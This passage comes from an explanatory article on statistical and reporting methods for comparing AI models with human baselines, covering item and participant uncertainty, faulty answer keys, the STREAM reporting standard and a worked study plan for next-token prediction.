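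Comparing the direction of an effect is safer. People probably remember similar word pairs better than dissimilar ones in both versions of a memory task, even if their scores differ. CogArena therefore also tests 39 such patterns, or signatures. But changing the task can also remove a signature. In one experiment, people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and answer faster when more dots move together. The agents saw one still screenshot at each step, so their failure to show this pattern wasn't evidence about how they judge motion.

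Fernandez and colleagues also separate signatures that go with good performance from those that are merely human preferences or biases. In sessions with enough data, four inexpensive models showed 31% of the performance signatures and 66% of the preference and bias signatures. For example, the models preferred saving more lives in moral dilemmas in every session that could test this, but they did not recognize previously seen pictures at above-chance rates in any session. A single likeness score would have combined both kinds of signature, so a model could raise its score by sharing people's preferences without matching their abilities.

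Researchers who borrow published human data can check it by having some people complete the new version of the task. Forty people working for half an hour at $15 an hour would cost $300 in wages. With a standard deviation of 10 points, their average would have a standard error of 1.6 points, small enough to detect the ten-point shift in the example. If their results match the published ones, the larger published dataset can serve as the baseline. Otherwise, the new data are the better reference, even with only forty participants.

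## Analysing and reporting the comparison

If 50 people answer the same 40 questions, the researchers have 2,000 answers. The human score can still be uncertain by eight percentage points in either direction, because those answers come from only 50 people and cover only 40 questions.

### Uncertainty from people and from items

Suppose the 50 people average 70%. If all 2,000 answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000), or 1.0 point, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 68% to 72%. But an able person tends to do well on all the questions, and an easy question is easy for nearly everyone. Allowing for both gives:

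standard error = √[V/P + D/K + E/(P × K)]

P is the number of people, K the number of questions, V the variance in ability between people, D the variance in difficulty between questions, and E the remaining variance. If ability has a standard deviation of 8 points and difficulty one of 25, the standard error is 4.2 points and the interval runs from 62% to 78%. Doubling the number of people lowers the standard error only to 4.1, while doubling the number of questions lowers it to 3.1.

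The difficulty term matters only if the claim goes beyond these 40 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (accuracy on all similar questions). For benchmark accuracy, the difficulty term drops out and the standard error in the example is 1.4 points.

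Psychologists face the same choice. As *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains, researchers who study logical puzzles usually want to draw conclusions about such puzzles in general, so they should treat the puzzles as a sample, just as they treat the participants. Mixed models can treat both as samples in a single analysis. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* warns that the older practice of running one analysis across participants and another across items still produces too many false positives.

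Questions that share a passage or a template add less information than separate ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with school maths problems, many of which share a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The usual 95% intervals hardly changed in width, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

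The design effect, a standard formula from survey research, describes the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions per source and ρ measures how similar the results from one source are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). For the maths templates ρ was about 0.74, so ten problems per template give a design effect of 7.7, and 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones.

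This problem is worse on some reading tests than on others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, but raised it by only a tenth on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage.

To account for variation among both people and passages, researchers can redraw each at random from the data, with repeats, recalculate the gap between people and model, and repeat the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. This needs a reasonable number of passages, because two passages give little information about how much passages differ. When Qiu redrew whole software projects in a test of programming tasks, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Researchers should therefore estimate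 ρ from a pilot or earlier results and use it to choose the number of passages.

If people and the model answer the same questions, researchers should analyze the difference question by question. Suppose a model gets 80% of 40 questions right, ten points more than the people. The model's score has a standard error of 6.3 points, and the gap has a standard error of 7.6 points if the two scores are treated as unrelated. If the same questions tend to be hard for both, with a correlation of 0.4, the standard error of the gap falls to about 6.1 points. The margin of error is then 12 points, which is larger than the gap, so the study shows that the model did better on these questions but not that it is better at questions of this kind. Miller recommends paired differences for comparing models with one another. Pairing may help less when comparing models with people, since NIST found that question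 writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models.

Standard formulas also usually give error bars that are far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* shows (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025). For someone who gets 20 out of 20 right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, an alternative for small samples, runs from 84% to 100%.

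### Which human score to compare with

Suppose five people score 30%, 70%, 72%, 74% and 84%, the first because they misunderstood the instructions. The mean is 66% and the median 72%. A model with 71% is above the mean, yet three of the five people did better. The mean is the natural choice for total output, such as the number of errors a group of proofreaders would catch. The median describes a typical person better when a few participants are confused. (The best score is partly luck, so it needs a retest on new items.)

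A majority vote, like the one behind QuALITY's human score, usually sets a higher standard than one person's answers. Declerck and colleagues found that SuperGLUE uses both. Most of its tasks use a majority vote, but WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, uses an average of individual scores. The human score for SQuAD 1.1, a reading test, was calculated by comparing one worker's answer with those of the others, which probably understates human accuracy.

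A percentile gives the share of people the model outperforms, and it needs an interval too. In the token game, even the smallest model that Shlegeris and colleagues tested beat all 60 players. If one person in 20 could beat that model, a random sample of 60 would still contain no such person 4.6% of the time. The result therefore supports the claim that the model is better than at least 95% of people like these players. To support a claim of 99%, the model would have to beat everyone in a sample of about 300. The players were staff, advisers and members of one Facebook group, so the result does not support the same claims about people in general.

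### When the answer key is wrong

A faulty answer key can make a model look superhuman even if it is worse than people at the task. Suppose the key to a yes-or-no test is wrong on 10% of the questions. People who know the true answer 95% of the time score 95% on the sound questions but only 5% on the faulty ones, or 86% overall. A model trained on data with the same labeling habits scores 93% on the sound questions and gives the key's wrong answer on 60% of the faulty ones. Its overall score is about 90%, four points above people's, because it repeats the key's errors more often than they do.

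Declerck and colleagues found faulty items in several SuperGLUE tasks. In one question about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. On the task containing that question, people scored 81.8 and the best system 89.6. The team also asked 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen to judge six WiC items. The majority disagreed with the answer key on three, and 52% of individual answers matched it, about what guessing would produce. Those three items are also in the paper's list of problematic examples, so the result can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

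An earlier study that the paper describes looked only at items on which all five annotators agreed. This shifted the comparison in people's favor by more than three points on average, and on some tasks the systems scored lower on these items than on the full test. The lower system scores are more informative, because keeping only items that people agree on would raise human scores even with a perfect answer key, but there is no obvious reason it would lower the systems' scores.

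*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can search, sort and compare them. People averaged 77.6 across 26 combinations of task and language, placing fourth among 14 entrants. The best model averaged 80.1, and the other two models ahead of people led by less than a point, too little to mean much.

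| Task | Agreement between the two annotators (1 = complete) | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling emotions in short texts | 0.39 | 45.8 | 75.4 |
| Grouping research papers by topic | 0.00 | 49.2 | 84.6 |
| Ranking search results (Core17) | 0.80 | 85.2 | 98.8 |
| Ranking search results (News21) | 0.85 | 92.7 | 100.0 |
| Grouping articles about cities | 0.91 | 97.6 | 100.0 |

The agreement figures come from different statistics, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The models' biggest leads in the table are on the two tasks where the annotators agreed least. In the emotion task, the answer key labels one text "joy" although its writer feels cheated because a partner spends hours a day gaming. The two annotators gave the same label to only 52% of the texts. When they disagreed, at most one of them could match the key, so their average accuracy could not have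 exceeded 76% with any key. The best model scored almost exactly 76%. El Assadi and colleagues suspect that it reproduced labeling patterns and did not understand emotions better.

Bad labels don't explain every lead, however. Models also beat people at ranking search results, where the annotators largely agreed. The human data are also limited. The annotators were co-authors, all men aged 20 to 35, with two for each English task and one for each task in another language. For grouping and ranking in English, the "95% confidence interval" is the range between two annotators' scores. The range between two randomly chosen people's scores has only a 50% chance of containing the population's median, so it is much too narrow. Seven of the 14 differences that the paper calls significant depend on these intervals.

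Researchers can test an answer key by having independent judges re-mark items without knowing which answer came from the key, a person or the model. The judges need a random sample of all items, because if they see only those that people got "wrong", corrections can only raise the human score. The report should then give the human and model scores under both the original and corrected keys. If the judges can't agree either, the item has no right answer, and it is better to compare the distribution of people's answers with the model's.

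### What a report should contain

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) turned recommendations from measurement theory and AI evaluation into a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline. They used it to review 115 baselines and found shortcomings in both method and documentation. Their data are public, and researchers can also use the checklist to plan a study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the review for two common faults: samples too small to give a stable figure, and claims that a model is "above human average" without saying which humans.

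STREAM itself has three items on human baselines, each with a minimum and a higher standard for full credit.

| Item | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | A suitable summary score | Its uncertainty, the reason for choosing it, and differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems such as low motivation |

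Developers have to give these details in their own report even if someone else ran the baseline. The standard covers only reporting, so a poor study can earn full credit if the report describes its flaws completely. Describing the flaws is still useful because readers can then discount the result.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, which Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also helped write. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. All three reports used versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind's gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores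 but no confidence intervals. Readers need both to judge the gap between model and human performance.

Reed and colleagues then added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level on the others, which readers could not have known from the original report. The virology scores are not directly comparable, though, because the experts had to find every correct option, while the model had to pick only one. When the test's makers gave o3 the harder format, it scored 44% instead of 59%, on a slightly different set of questions. The experts would probably have scored higher in the easier format too. These reports are now more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was already becoming more detailed.

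### A study plan for next-token prediction

The following plan is for researchers who want to know whether a current model predicts the next token of web text better than people do. The main claim is a task claim about fluent adult readers with a little practice. A smaller second stage tests how well the best of them can do.

The population is adults who read English fluently and have finished upper secondary school. The researchers recruit 100 of them near two test centers, with quotas for age, sex and education. Testing in person keeps participants from asking a chatbot.

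The text comes from web pages published after the model's training data ends. Participants read up to 120 tokens and guess the next five, one at a time, seeing the right token after each guess. Each person does this for 24 passages, which makes 120 guesses. Taking all 120 from one page would be easier for the participant but would give much less information. If the correlation ρ for tokens from the same page is 0.05, those guesses would be equivalent to about 17 independent ones, whereas 24 groups of five are equivalent to about 100. The pool has 480 passages, and five people see each one.

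The first session lasts two hours and starts with instructions and a qualification round of ten obvious completions. Participants must get at least eight right and can try again once after an explanation. Someone with a 97% chance of getting each one right would fail a single attempt about three times in 1,000, so the round removes people who misunderstood the task and keeps those who are merely bad at it. Participants then practise for an hour, making roughly 100 guesses at the pace of the earlier study.

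The test takes place in a second two-hour session on another day. Participants have 60 seconds per guess, compared with an average of about 36 seconds in the earlier study, and a missing answer counts as wrong. They earn $30 an hour plus 25 cents for each correct guess in the test.

The ten best performers then practise for another 20 hours and each make 500 guesses on new passages. Only the new guesses count, because choosing the top scorers favors people who got lucky. Participant pay for both stages comes to about $21,000, excluding rooms and staff.

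On the model's side, the researchers:

- give it the same tokens of context that participants see, and report a second run with the whole preceding page separately;
- take one guess per token, using a few-shot prompt if the model is a chatbot that would otherwise reply to the text;
- leave out line breaks and other invisible tokens for both sides;
- compare whole words if the model's tokenizer differs from the one in the game;
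- run GPT-Neo-125M on the same passages, to connect the results with the earlier study.

The researchers publish their analysis plan before the first session. The main result is the model's accuracy minus the average person's on the same tokens, with a confidence interval computed by resampling people and passages together. The researchers also fix the exclusion rules, the definition of a whole-word token, and a five-point margin for calling the two scores close when neither is clearly ahead. The answer key needs no checking here because the right token is the one the writer used.

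If accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across people, 30 across tokens and 10 across passages, the margin of error for the gap is just under 3 points. The main claim probably needs less precision than that. If the gap is close to the 27 points between people and GPT-3, 20 participants would be enough. The other 80 help to estimate the percentile and give the second stage more candidates to choose from.

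### What each result would justify

| Result | Sentence |
|---|---|
| The interval for the gap lies wholly above zero | "Given 120 tokens of context, the model guessed the next token of recent web pages more often than fluent adults with an hour's practice, by X points (95% interval A to B)." |
| The interval lies wholly below zero | The same sentence with the adults ahead |
| The interval includes zero and stays within five points of it | "The model and the average participant were within five points of each other." |
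| The interval includes zero and extends beyond five points | "The study was too imprecise to tell which was more accurate." |
| The model leads on all tokens but not clearly on whole-word tokens | "The model was better at guessing tokens, but the study found no clear lead on whole words." |
| The model outscores every participant | "The model beat all 100 participants, and probably at least 97% of people like them." |
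| The ten best are still clearly behind after 20 hours | "The ten best of 100 participants remained X points behind after 20 more hours of practice." |
| The ten best draw level or pull ahead | "Some people can match the model after about 20 hours of practice." |

If several rows apply, the report should include the sentence from each. For example, a model can have a clear lead over the average participant and also outscore all 100 participants. None of the rows justifies calling the model "superhuman at language" or saying that nobody could catch up.

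The plan excludes human perplexity because asking people to compare pairs of tokens has not produced a reliable figure, and an unreliable one would probably attract more attention than the accuracy result.

### When to report no human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* expects most good reasons for omitting a human baseline to be of two kinds. The study may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or the human score may be uninformative because the task is trivial for people or weaker models already score far above experts. Developers should state the reason and support it, for instance by estimating what the study would have cost.

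It is also better to print no human figure than one measured on a different version of the task, one based on two or three colleagues, or one whose source nobody can trace. By this standard, OpenAI would have omitted its figure of 1 to 2 for human perplexity on LAMBADA, for which it gave no source.

A score still needs a reference point. For dangerous capabilities, STREAM suggests asking a panel of experts which scores would worry them. It is best to do this before anyone sees the results, so that the model's score can't influence the threshold. Developers of less advanced models can compare them with a stronger model on the same test. A simple rule also makes a good reference, such as copying the market price in forecasting or always guessing the most common next word in text prediction.

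Comparing a model with other models has a drawback that STREAM calls ratcheting. If every new model looks only slightly better than the one before, readers may not notice how capable the models have become. Keeping one old model in every comparison makes the total change visible.
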